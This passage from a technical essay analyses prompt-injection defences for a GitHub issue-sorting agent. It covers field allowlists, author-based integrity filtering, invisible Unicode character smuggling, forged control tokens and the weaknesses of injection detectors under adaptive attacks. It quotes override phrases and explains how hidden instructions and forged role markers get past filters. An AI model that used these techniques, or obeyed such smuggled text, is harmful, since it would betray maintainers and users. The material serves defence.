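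GitHub's *Templating* sets out an allowlist for these expressions. It permits the event's properties, the name of the repository, the account that triggered the run, some details of the run, and the outputs of earlier steps. Any other expression produces an error that names it and lists permitted ones. The prompt therefore cannot draw on credentials, environment variables or the project's configuration variables.

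The list's stated purpose is to keep secrets and environment variables away from the model, which protects against leaks but much less against injections. The documentation permits event properties through a single pattern, `github.event.*`, where the asterisk stands for any property. Read literally, the pattern covers issue titles and bodies, comment text and pull request branch names, as well as any free-text property GitHub adds later. The compiler may apply a narrower list than the documentation describes, but a maintainer who relies on the documentation cannot assume so.

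The pattern for earlier steps is just as broad. If a step fetches a stranger's comment and outputs it, the prompt can include that output even though no expression in the prompt mentions a comment. The list controls where in the workflow a value comes from, not who wrote it.

The list's ban on functions such as `toJson()`, which converts a whole record into text, does help against injections, perhaps incidentally. Wang and colleagues count the function as a source of tainted text because one short expression can bring in every field an outsider wrote. Without it, a maintainer has to name each field she wants. In the 40-field example, she could still admit the 2 fields that are both useful and dangerous, but she would be unlikely to admit the other 10 free-text fields by accident.

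For text that the agent needs, GitHub offers a sanitised title, a sanitised body, and a combined version of the two, which a maintainer can use instead of the raw properties. Automated cleaning cannot remove a plainly worded request, though, because such a request contains only ordinary words.

For numeric fields the system can do better. Pull request 16515 added a check, while the workflow runs, that fields meant to hold numbers contain only numbers. Although GitHub assigns issue numbers itself, the check means the program no longer depends on every event filling the field in the same way. If a sentence appeared where a number belonged, the check would catch it regardless of what the sentence meant.

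Maintainers can also import instructions from other files or from web pages. GitHub restricts imported files to the repository's `.github` folder and checks them for forbidden expressions. It places no such restriction on web addresses, so whoever controls an imported page can write part of the agent's instructions.

### Five levels of trust

An expression list selects by field, so it treats a title written by a maintainer the same as one written by a stranger. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a second filter for the same system. This filter selects by author and gives each issue, comment, pull request or code change one of five levels.

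| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the project's main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and from new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the project has blocked |

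A maintainer sets a minimum level for each workflow, and the agent receives only items at or above it. The filter can only narrow what the workflow's credentials allow it to read. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review or restructure code, "approved" for agents that update documentation, and "unapproved" for agents that sort issues.

Behind the levels is a method called decentralised information flow control, which FIDES, a research project on agent security, also uses in a similar form. Each item and each agent carries two sets of tags. Secrecy tags record where information came from, and integrity tags record how far the project trusts it. Let *S*(*r*) and *I*(*r*) be the secrecy and integrity tags of an item *r*, *S*(*a*) the secrecy tags of the agent, and *M* the integrity tags it requires. The agent may read the item only if

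*S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊇ *M*

To read an item, an agent must have clearance for every source the item came from, and the item must carry every integrity tag the agent requires. Suppose a contributor's comment is tagged "unapproved" and a member's comment is tagged both "unapproved" and "approved". An agent that requires both tags can read the member's comment but not the contributor's. An agent that requires any integrity tag can't read an item that has none, so the rule denies access by default.

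The part of the program that compares the sets does not interpret the tags. A separate component, called a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns them. GitHub could add another source, such as a different company's issue tracker, by writing another guard, without changing the comparison. This keeps the critical check small, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for protection mechanisms, but the check can give the wrong result if a guard assigns the wrong tags.

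An author's relation to the repository is a crude measure of trust, so maintainers can adjust the level of a person or a single item. The filter works out the level in this order:

1. The author's relation to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the author is a user or bot on the trusted list, the item rises to "approved".
3. If a maintainer has given the item one of the project's approval labels, it rises to "approved".
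4. If a maintainer has endorsed it with a reaction such as a thumbs-up, it rises to "approved".
5. If a maintainer has added a disapproving reaction, the item can rise no higher than a set level, normally "none", whatever happened in steps 2 to 4.
6. If the project has blocked the author, the agent never sees the item.

If a stranger's issue starts at "none", one maintainer's approval label raises it to "approved", and another maintainer's later thumbs-down returns it to "none". When maintainers disagree, the text stays out of the prompt, as a fail-safe default requires.

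The blocked list is a denylist. It would be weak on its own because a blocked person can open a new account, but the new account starts at "none", so a workflow with a higher minimum excludes it. The list matters most for a workflow that admits everyone, but it is also easiest to evade there.

A project whose agent applies labels should keep approval labels out of the set that the agent may use. One of the approval labels in GitHub Next's example is "triaged", which is the kind of label somebody might ask an issue-sorting agent to add. The approval is supposed to come from a maintainer. If a project's setup also accepted the label from the agent, a stranger could get their own text approved by persuading the agent to label the issue.

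### The issue sorter at "approved" and at "unapproved"

Suppose the small open-source project receives 20 issues in a week. Maintainers wrote 3, past code contributors wrote 5, and strangers with no history in the project wrote 12. One stranger's issue contains an injection, and another stranger's issue reports a crash that destroys users' data.

| Minimum level | Issues the agent reads | Reads the injection | Reads the crash report |
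|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3 | No | No |
| Unapproved | 8 | No | No |
| None | 20 | Yes | Yes |

With the minimum set to "approved", the agent sorts 3 issues, all from people who could have labelled them themselves. At "unapproved", the level that GitHub Next suggests for this work, it also sorts the 5 from people who already know the project. It doesn't read the other 12, which are the main reason for having an issue sorter. Lowering the minimum to "none" lets in both the crash report and the injection, because the filter checks only the author's standing with the project and both came from strangers.

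A maintainer could read the 12 issues and endorse the genuine ones. For labelling, this saves almost no work, because a maintainer who reads an issue carefully enough to endorse it could also pick one of the four labels. Endorsement is more useful for the agent's other tasks, such as searching the private tracker, which it could do only for endorsed issues. A separate agent with no access to the tracker and no power to comment could label all the issues. The injection might then cause a wrong label, but it could not reveal an unfixed security hole.

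A patient attacker can also easily avoid being "unapproved" by correcting a spelling mistake to become a contributor. This takes some time and leaves a record with the maintainers, which probably discourages bulk attacks like the one in September more than targeted ones.

The agent gives no sign that it has skipped the crash report, but GitHub Agentic Workflows logs each item the filter removes and shows the number removed per tool and per user. A maintainer who checks these counts after the first week would find the 12 missing issues.

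Whether the filter applies also depends on how the text reaches the agent. GitHub Next describes the filter as acting on what the agent retrieves through GitHub's tools. A title that an expression inserts directly into the prompt bypasses those tools, so a maintainer should not count on the filter to remove it. This strengthens the case for Wang and colleagues' advice, because if the prompt contains only the issue's number and the agent has to fetch the rest, the text passes through the filter before it reaches the model.

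### When the account is not the author

Filtering by author treats the account that posted a text as evidence of who wrote it. Settings that restrict who may trigger an agent are weaker, because they check only the person making the request. If a maintainer asks an agent to summarise a discussion, she passes the check, and strangers' comments enter the prompt with her request. The attack on Copilot worked this way, with a trusted person starting the agent on an outsider's text. Integrity filtering is stricter because it assigns each item its own integrity level.

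But everything in a private repository counts as "approved", including the issue sorter's private tracker. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's email there, the email gets the same level as the maintainer's own notes, and the agent can read it at either of the settings above. Outside text, such as a library's release notes, also becomes "approved" when a trusted bot quotes it. The filter records only who posted the text, while full provenance would also include where it came from.

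Endorsements have a similar weakness. A maintainer who gives an issue a thumbs-up has normally read only the formatted page, so her approval should cover only the text that remains after a program removes hidden comments. It should also lapse if the reporter edits the issue.

An attacker may also take over a trusted account. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter would then keep marking everything the account posts as "approved". The remaining protection would have to come from limits on what the agent can do, and those are incomplete. The system tracks secrecy tags but does not yet use them to block anything, so it cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reports that Noma Security demonstrated such a leak from the system in July 2026, under the name GitLost.

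Finally, the identity check may be wrong. Claude Code's GitHub Action once trusted any GitHub App, the kind of account a program uses to act on GitHub. Anyone can register an app, so the rule let in accounts that no maintainer had considered. Like the asterisk in `github.event.*`, it allowed a whole category when the developer should have listed each member. The trusted-bots setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows avoids this mistake by requiring the maintainer to name each additional bot.

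## Filtering characters and control tokens inside a field

After filtering by field and author, the issue sorter still has to read some text from strangers to be useful. The program can block particular characters in that text, and some are worth blocking because they reach the model without appearing on a maintainer's screen.

### Text that a person cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point, includes a block of "tag" characters from U+E0000 to U+E007F. The block mirrors ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that virtually no font renders these tag characters. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, includes the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets. Many browsers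 show only the brackets, but a script that lists code points finds all 14 characters. Some readers saw a row of accented letters instead, because their browsers detected the wrong encoding.

Anyone who opened the issue's source text could have seen the hidden comment in the attack on Copilot, but tag characters normally stay invisible even there.

A model can read tag characters because its tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, works on the stored bytes. A reader of the Language Log post noted that each tag letter takes four bytes, of which the first three never change and the fourth is the ordinary letter's code number plus 64. Cisco explains that the tokeniser splits off the constant part, leaving the model with something close to the original letters. In January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside used text written in tag characters to make ChatGPT produce an image. Embrace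 The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on a security blog, soon advised developers to remove tag characters from both prompts and responses.

How often models obey hidden text depends on whether they can run code and whether the prompt explains the encoding. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, inserted invisible instructions to give a wrong answer into 30 trivia questions and graded 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without code execution or an explanation, the models followed at most 1.1 per cent of the instructions. When they could run Python code, the rate ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. When the system prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98 to 100 per cent for the most susceptible combinations.

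A stranger who can write only an issue body cannot explain the encoding in the system prompt. They could explain it in the issue's visible text, but a maintainer might notice. The issue sorter, which can't run code, is therefore at fairly low risk, while an agent that investigates failing tests is at higher risk.

### How the denylist grew

Removing only the tag block leaves other invisible characters in the field. These include Unicode's 256 variation selectors, which choose the form of the preceding character. Each selector can stand for one of the 256 values of a byte, so a string of selectors can represent any data. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tokenisers typically encode each selector as a fixed group of tokens.

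In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, the blog's author showed that two invisible characters are enough, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. If *k* invisible characters are available, a hidden text of *n* bytes needs about

8*n* / log₂ *k*

of them. With all 256 variation selectors, 12 letters take 12 invisible characters. With only two, as in Graves's zero-width test, they take 96.

A denylist that misses any two invisible characters leaves a channel for hidden messages. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as "Control" or "Format". In a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, 130 of them had no visible effect, which makes 8,385 possible pairs. Even a single invisible character could carry a message by its presence or absence after each visible letter.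 Embrace The Red says its own detection tool probably misses some invisible characters.

The later entries on the list probably matter less than the first, because models seldom decode two-character schemes unprompted. But which encoding a model follows more often varies by company. With code execution and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters. Graves suspects that differences in tokenisers or training data are the cause. According to Embrace The Red, some companies have also begun handling tag characters before they reach the model, which could produce the same difference.

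Some filters count invisible characters instead of removing them. Cisco published a rule that raises an alarm at more than ten tag characters. The flag of England, one of the few legitimate uses of these characters, contains six, so two English flags in a message about football would trigger the alarm, while a hidden instruction of ten letters would not.

### Three filters on the same strings

Suppose one program removes tag characters, variation selectors, and the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner. A second admits only the line break and characters in the Unicode categories for letters, combining marks, numbers, punctuation, symbols and spaces. A third admits only printable ASCII and the line break.

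| Text in the issue | Remove listed ranges | Admit listed categories | Admit ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in tag characters | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Instruction in variation selectors | Removed | Gets through | Removed |
| Instruction in two invisible mathematical signs | Gets through | Removed | Removed |
| Instruction in plain English | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
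| Flag of England | Becomes a black flag | Becomes a black flag | Lost |
| Family emoji made of joined people | Splits into separate people | Splits into separate people | Lost |
| Hindi word with a joiner | Joiner lost | Joiner lost | Lost |
| "José", with é as one code point | Unchanged | Unchanged | Becomes "Jos" |

The second program admits variation selectors because Unicode classes them as combining marks, along with the vowel signs that Hindi needs. Like `github.event.*`, the category includes more than its name suggests. Allowing letters is not entirely safe either, since Unicode classes a blank character called the Hangul filler as a letter. A designer who allows characters by script, such as Latin and Devanagari, still has to decide separately about the many accents, joiners and variation selectors that belong to no particular script.

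ASCII filtering is the only one of the three that removes every invisible instruction in the table, but it makes the issue sorter useless to many people. It would reduce a bug report in Hindi to a few spaces and punctuation marks. The filter does much less harm to branch names, which developers usually write in ASCII. Its designer can choose a different set of characters for each field.

A program can also admit a character only in a particular sequence. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that the English flag emoji consists of a black flag, five tag letters spelling the region's code, and a tag that ends the sequence. A program could admit tag characters only in this exact sequence and those for Scotland and Wales. Joiners need more elaborate rules, because Indic scripts use them in many words. The Unicode Consortium's rules limit joiners in identifiers,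 such as usernames, to certain contexts, but ordinary prose is less regular.

*Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, by Bray and Hoffman, recommends three subsets of Unicode for internet standards, which a developer could use as ready-made allowlists. An earlier draft by Bray and Hoffman lists control codes, surrogates (halves of characters), and code points that Unicode reserves as "noncharacters" as problem characters, because they can make software malfunction. Tag characters are in none of these groups, so the subsets do not solve the problem of invisible text.

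### Decoding, canonicalising and checking again

Even with a perfect list, a character filter can fail if a later step changes the text. GitHub can deliver its event records in JSON, a text format in which a program may write any character as a code made of ASCII characters. Bray (2025) gives an example in which 12 ASCII characters represent a single code point. An ASCII filter that ran before JSON decoding would therefore let through any Unicode character written this way.

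The next step is canonicalisation, because Unicode often has several ways to write the same text. The é in "José" can be one code point, or an e followed by a combining accent. The ASCII filter turns the first version into "Jos" and the second into "Jose", so a program should convert both to the same form before filtering. *Data interference* (2025) distinguishes this canonical equivalence, between sequences that should always look alike, from compatibility equivalence, between characters that have the same abstract meaning but look different.

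Compatibility conversion turns the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones. If a program converts text after checking it for forbidden strings, a forbidden string written in full-width letters passes the check and is then converted to its ordinary form. The conversion also turns *x*² into *x*2, which could ruin a bug report about a formula. The program can avoid both problems by checking a converted copy and sending the model the text in canonical form.

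After filtering, the program has to check again, because removing characters can bring others together. AWS found this flaw in a Java filter that people commonly recommend online. Java stores each tag character as two surrogates, a "high" half and a "low" half:

1. An attacker writes two high halves followed by two low halves.
2. The middle two form a tag character, and the filter removes it.
3. The outer two are now next to each other and form a new tag character.

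The filter has already passed that point, so the new character reaches the model. AWS's corrected version also removes unpaired halves, and it repeats the whole process until the text stops changing. Removing the unpaired halves is enough here, because nothing remains that could form a new pair. Repetition protects more generally, because once a pass removes nothing, the text contains nothing on the list, whatever earlier passes brought together. A program can also replace each removed character with a visible placeholder, which keeps its neighbours apart.

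Both versions contain further mistakes. The original filter's comparison leaves out the first and last code points of the tag block, so two invisible characters survive, which is in principle all Sneaky Bits needs. The correction covers the whole block, but its test for surrogates checks only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point. It therefore also deletes about 2,000 rare Chinese characters and Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and tests using only English text and common emoji would not reveal this.

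Official guidance on such problems is partly out of date. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* carries a notice that nobody has maintained it since 2014 and that some of its recommendations may be misleading.

### Refusing real control tokens

A denylist of control tokens can be complete because only the model's maker can add to the reserved set. Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's first models marked the start and end of a user's message with ordinary strings, so a user could type the same strings and break the structure of the conversation. Later versions use tokens that exist only as ID numbers, so no text a user types should produce them.

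Whether text typed into a field can become a control token depends on the tokeniser's settings. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. By default, the tokeniser converts a typed copy of the marker that opens the assistant's reply into that marker's single reserved ID. With one setting changed, it converts the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* confirms that the unsafe setting is the default.

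Other software has safer defaults. A port of OpenAI's tokeniser raises an error when its input contains the text of a control token, though a developer can have it encode the text normally instead, according to its documentation, pub.dev's *encode method*. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for adapting models, always encodes such strings as regular text.

Encoding is usually better than refusing, because people have good reasons to write about control tokens. In *Disallowed special token found*, the user krzysztop reports that a coding assistant rejected a repository for learning about language models because its files contained control tokens. Refusal would also let any stranger halt the issue sorter by typing one. Accepting a typed token as real can be worse. *Token Injection* (Ding, 2025) showed that control tokens in a user's prompt can crash the software that serves a model, sometimes for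 every user at once.

Even the right setting comes too late if the program has already joined the whole prompt into one string. The developer's markers and the stranger's are then identical. If the tokeniser treats markers as control tokens, the stranger's work too, and if it treats them as text, the developer's stop working. The program has to encode each piece separately and insert the control tokens by ID:

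control ID + encode(title and body) + control ID

The program can check that the encoded title and body contain no control-token IDs. This check catches every control token, however disguised, because it examines the IDs that the model will receive. It can miss one only if the program later turns the IDs back into text and encodes that text again.

Mistral's software converts messages directly to token IDs, while, according to Mistral, Hugging Face's software builds a string first. Willison hoped that Hugging Face's template function correctly handled control markers in untrusted text, but he wanted confirmation. A developer should test this by putting a marker in a message and checking the resulting IDs.

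If the program can only work with strings, it must remove the markers' text before joining the pieces. StruQ, a defence that trains models to keep instructions and data apart, does this with its own delimiters. Removing text this way brings back the problem in the Java filter, because a marker split around a second copy of itself becomes whole when the filter removes the copy. The list of markers also has to change whenever the project switches models. Companies that sell access to closed models often keep their templates secret, so customers have to rely on those companies for this protection.

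### Text that only looks like a control token

An attacker can also type text that resembles a marker. The tokeniser correctly encodes it as ordinary text, but the model may still treat what follows as a new message from the user. In October 2026, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* by putting forged markers and a request written in a user's style into tool results.

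The researchers compared how often each model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it directly and when the request arrived in a tool's result. Claude Opus 5 did so 28.6 per cent of the time for direct requests and 29.7 per cent for requests in tool results, so the forged requests worked about as well as real ones. Across six models, the rate for tool results was between 63 and 104 per cent of the rate for direct requests. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the rate was 72.5 per cent. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, and the attack might have succeeded less often against a tool that removed some of them.

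A model could tell who wrote each message by finding the last real control token and reading the role after it. But during training, the style of a message and the ordinary text around it nearly always indicate the same role as the token, so a model can learn to rely on those instead. Ye and colleagues had already shown the effect of style, and Edelman and colleagues separated it from the effect of structure by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style rarely did. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to style.

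In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in products. They automated the search for effective forgeries without knowing the targets' templates, and their attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average against seven closed agents in a standard test. They also examined 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 flaws that the vendors confirmed. They blame the lack of strict separation between control tokens and content, but they could not inspect the closed models' tokenisers, so some of the attacks may have worked only because the forgeries resembled the real templates.

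Encoding real markers as text is still worthwhile. Edelman and colleagues cite a 2026 study of four open models in which forgeries were less effective than real control tokens, though they think the study's attack was poorly implemented. Training helps only against the kind of forgery it covers. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, it still accepted forged markers in its own format, and training it on forged markers did not help it resist misleading style.

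A denylist also cannot cover every forged marker, because there is no clear limit to which strings resemble a real one. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that forged markers keep working after alterations that would defeat a rule-based filter. The issue sorter could refuse angle brackets and vertical bars in titles, which would block the most common formats. But this would also garble a title such as "List<String> crashes on startup", and an attacker could use square brackets instead.

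## Filtering by meaning with phrase lists and trained detectors

Character filters do not stop an injection written in plain English, without invisible characters or forged markers. To stop it, a program has to filter by meaning. The simplest attempt is a phrase list, which rejects any text containing wording typical of injections, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions.

### One request, endless wordings

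A phrase list is a denylist, and the set of wordings it has to block is open-ended. Suppose an attacker can fill each of eight positions in a sentence with any of ten words without changing the request. That gives 100 million (10⁸) wordings, and a list of a million whole sentences would cover 1 per cent of them. Shorter entries cover more wordings but also match innocent text. An entry for "ignore previous instructions" would block a bug report saying that two blank lines make the program's parser ignore previous instructions.

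An attacker can also leave out the sentence altogether. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences with a program that writes and refines injections automatically. The program tried misspellings, other languages, several encodings, poems, and text laid out as code or as a system log. Many of the injections that worked did not openly try to override anything, and some presented the harmful action as a routine step required by company policy.

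A program can catch some paraphrases of known injections by converting each text into an embedding and refusing any text whose embedding is close to that of a known injection. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of this kind and four other lightweight ones on small open models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with elaborate reasoning consistently got past them. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model produced forbidden content, so their result is only loose evidence about issue bodies.

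### Whether a detector is still a denylist

Developers train a detector on examples of injections and of harmless text, and it learns to give any new text *x* a score *s*(*x*). The program refuses texts that score at or above a threshold *τ*, so the denylist becomes

*B* = { *x* in *U* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* }

This *B* includes texts that nobody has listed, which is an advance on a phrase list. But the program still admits *U* − *B*, so an attack that the detector does not recognise gets in by default. Lowering *τ* catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless text. Adjusting *τ* has limited effect with PromptGuard, a small detector published by Meta, because most of its scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8.

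How far a detector generalises depends on its training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested PromptGuard on about 1,000 simulated tool results that contained malicious requests. They tested each request both on its own and after a stock demand to ignore all previous instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, PromptGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 38.6 to 0.1 per cent when the stock demand was present, but only from 34.4 to 33.8 per cent when it was absent. A phrase list containing only the stock demand might have done about as well on this test.

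### Blocking the text or cutting out a part

PromptGuard is a blocking detector, so the program rejects the whole text if PromptGuard's score is too high. DataSentinel also blocks text, but it first tests the text on a language model that its developers trained to be easily diverted by injections. The program instructs this model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the code, the program blocks the text on the assumption that something in it diverted the model.

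The other design removes the suspected injection and lets the rest through. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model to check a text for an injection and copy out any it finds. The program then looks for the closest match to that copy in the text and deletes it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues developed DataFilter, a model with 8 billion parameters that copies out the text without the injection. It also reads the user's request, which helps it identify what belongs in the text. The researchers made three attacked versions of each of 19,000 harmless examples, with the injection at the beginning, the end or a random point. Early versions of the filter sometimes deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the text, so the researchers added examples that break off abruptly to train the model to stop where the real text stops. In a structured record, the program filters each name and value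 separately, because filtering the record as one string can break its format.

In the issue sorter, a false alarm from a blocking detector would discard an entire crash report, while one from a removal filter might discard only a sentence. The missing sentence is harder to notice, though, and bug reports are full of legitimate sentences that look like commands, such as "Open the settings, delete the profile and restart" in an explanation of how to reproduce a fault.

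Like other strict filters, a blocking detector lets an outsider keep a legitimate issue from reaching the agent. If the program checks the issue and its comments together, the outsider can do this by pasting a well-known injection into a comment.

### Results on fixed attacks

A fixed attack uses wording chosen without regard to the defence being tested. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried four such attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent with tools such as email and a calendar carries out 97 tasks.

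Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, tested the same defences on 13 datasets covering question answering, document search and work with long texts. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, was much smaller. The injected requests included adding phishing links and faking a server failure. The table gives the success rate of the most successful fixed attack in each study and the share of tasks the system completed when it was not under attack.

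| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | 13 datasets: attack success | 13 datasets: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 85% | 74% |
| PromptGuard (blocks) | 35.7% | 71.1% | 30% | 66% |
| DataSentinel (blocks) | 36.7% | 36.6% | 26% | 55% |
| PromptArmor (cuts) | 2.5% | 72.2% | 58% | 74% |
| DataFilter (cuts) | 1.2% | 79.4% | 37% | 63% |

The removal filters look far better than the blocking detectors on AgentDojo but somewhat worse on the 13 datasets. If a developer chose a filter based on only one of these studies, it could easily perform worse than expected, even if attackers never adapted to it.

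Both groups of researchers had a stake in the outcome. Wang, Chen and colleagues were testing their own filter, and they had to rebuild PromptArmor because its developers had not released the code. Yin and colleagues had developed an attack, so weak defences made their results more impressive. The two studies also used different tasks, and long texts seem to be especially hard for the filters. On one of the 13 datasets, which requires finding a passage in a long text, the main model completed every task on its own but only 34 per cent with DataFilter and 8 per cent with DataSentinel.

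The figures for completed tasks may also understate how much filters interfere with an agent's work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, found that existing tests mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies in full. A filter can discard much of the outside text in such a task without affecting the result. It would do more damage when an agent has to follow a configuration file or act differently depending on what it finds, as it does when a maintainer asks it to investigate failing tests.

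### Results when the attacker adapts

An adaptive attack is tuned to a particular defence, sometimes only slightly. For example, Wang, Chen and colleagues hand-wrote several injections that addressed DataFilter directly and tried to persuade it to pass the malicious request as clean data. These attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time.

The attack that Nasr and colleagues used on AgentDojo is much stronger, because it learns from its failures:

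1. A language model proposes several injections.
2. The program tries each one on the defended agent.
3. A second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
4. The first model receives a selection of past attempts with their scores and tries to improve on them.

The process stops after 800 tries. When the defence is a detector, the attacker also sees the detector's confidence score. Yin and colleagues instead trained a small model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. Their attacker could see only the defended system's output. At first nearly every attempt failed, which gave the model little to learn from. They therefore kept its attempts varied and gave extra weight to the rare successes. They trained it on 100 examples from one dataset and tested it on all 13 datasets.

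| Defence | Trained attacker, one try | Trained attacker, best of ten tries | Search attack, up to 800 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| PIGuard (blocks) | 82% | 92% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 52% | 63% | not tested |
| PromptArmor | 92% | 100% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 49% | 71% | 83% |

The first two columns come from Yin and colleagues. In the last column, the results for PromptArmor and DataFilter come from Wang, Chen and colleagues, who obtained them from one of the search attack's developers, so all the evidence in that column comes from one group. The results for no defence, PromptGuard and PIGuard are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

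PromptGuard and PromptArmor hardly reduced these attackers' success. DataFilter did better, but about half of the trained attacker's injections still succeeded on the first try. DataSentinel's average is misleading because it combines two very different results. On a set of short questions, the system completed 99 per cent of its tasks, and 83 per cent of single attack attempts succeeded. On the dataset of passages in long texts, only 2 per cent succeeded, but the system completed only 8 per cent of its tasks.

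In a separate attack, Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel every time. Their trained attacker found a text that changed the task from judging a passage's sentiment to judging whether it was spam. The text redefined the original task without contradicting it, and DataSentinel's model evidently still repeated the secret code. This kind of test shows how a text affects the detector's model on the detector's task, and an attacker can look for text that affects the main model differently.

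Newer main models resist fixed attacks without a detector, which makes such attacks even less useful for judging one. In the same study, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every fixed attack, but the search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. PIGuard lowered this to 49 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 72 to 54 per cent.

Human attackers did at least as well as the automated attacks. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, entrants defeated every defence, including two detectors. The researchers include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so companies that deploy such defences have good reason to know the results.

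### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

A detector can have impressive accuracy and still be wrong most times that it raises an alarm. Suppose that one catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless texts. A company gives it 100,000 texts, of which 10 are attacks. It catches about 10 of them (9.9 on average), but also raises about 1,000 false alarms among the 99,990 harmless texts. If π is the share of texts that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

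π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

Someone who spends a minute on each alarm will need nearly 17 hours to find the 10 attacks. A program that acts on the alarms automatically will block about 100 harmless texts for every attack it stops. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be genuine.

The second calculation concerns an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt passes with probability *p* = 1%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

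1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. In tests by Yin and colleagues, 49 per cent of single attempts against DataFilter succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have produced at least one success 99.9 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 71 per cent, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. First-attempt success ranged from 5 per cent on one dataset to 82 per cent on another. The 63 per cent figure is therefore too high for an attacker who repeats much the same text, but it may be far too low for one who learns from each failure.

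Adding a second detector helps less than it would if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. In that case, two detectors that each miss 1 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000. The openly published detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are all small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless prompts, so they are likely to miss similar attacks. The researchers report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

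### What a detector is still good for

A defender can reply that most attackers are not research teams with 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In their tests, the search attack typically needed 13 tries to find its first success against an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one of four detectors in place, it needed between 21 and 46, counting only the cases in which it succeeded. A program can still make 46 tries quickly.

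Detectors can also warn people. A bulk campaign like the one in September depends on reusing similar text, and a detector that recognises the text can alert maintainers before anyone has studied it. False alarms are also much less of a problem for a small project. At 20 issues a week, the invented detector would raise about 10 false alarms a year, which a maintainer could easily read.

The maintainers may get no warning if the attacker tests the attack elsewhere first. Anyone can download PromptGuard or DataFilter, and an open-source project usually publishes the workflow that runs its agent. An attacker can therefore build a private copy of the issue sorter, as Aikido's researchers did with Gemini CLI's workflow, and keep trying until an attack works, so the maintainers would see only the successful attempt. Even a company's private classifier can fail in live use, as the one protecting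 Microsoft 365 Copilot did against the EchoLeak attack.

The best argument for detectors is that they examine the titles and bodies that an allowlist of fields has to let in. They can also be fast and inexpensive. Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent to an AgentDojo task.

An alarm is therefore a good reason to withhold an issue from the agent until a maintainer has read it, but the project shouldn't trust an issue just because it triggered no alarm. If the project let a detector raise strangers' issues from "none" to "approved", an attacker who got past the detector would also get past the filter by author.

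### An allowlist of meanings

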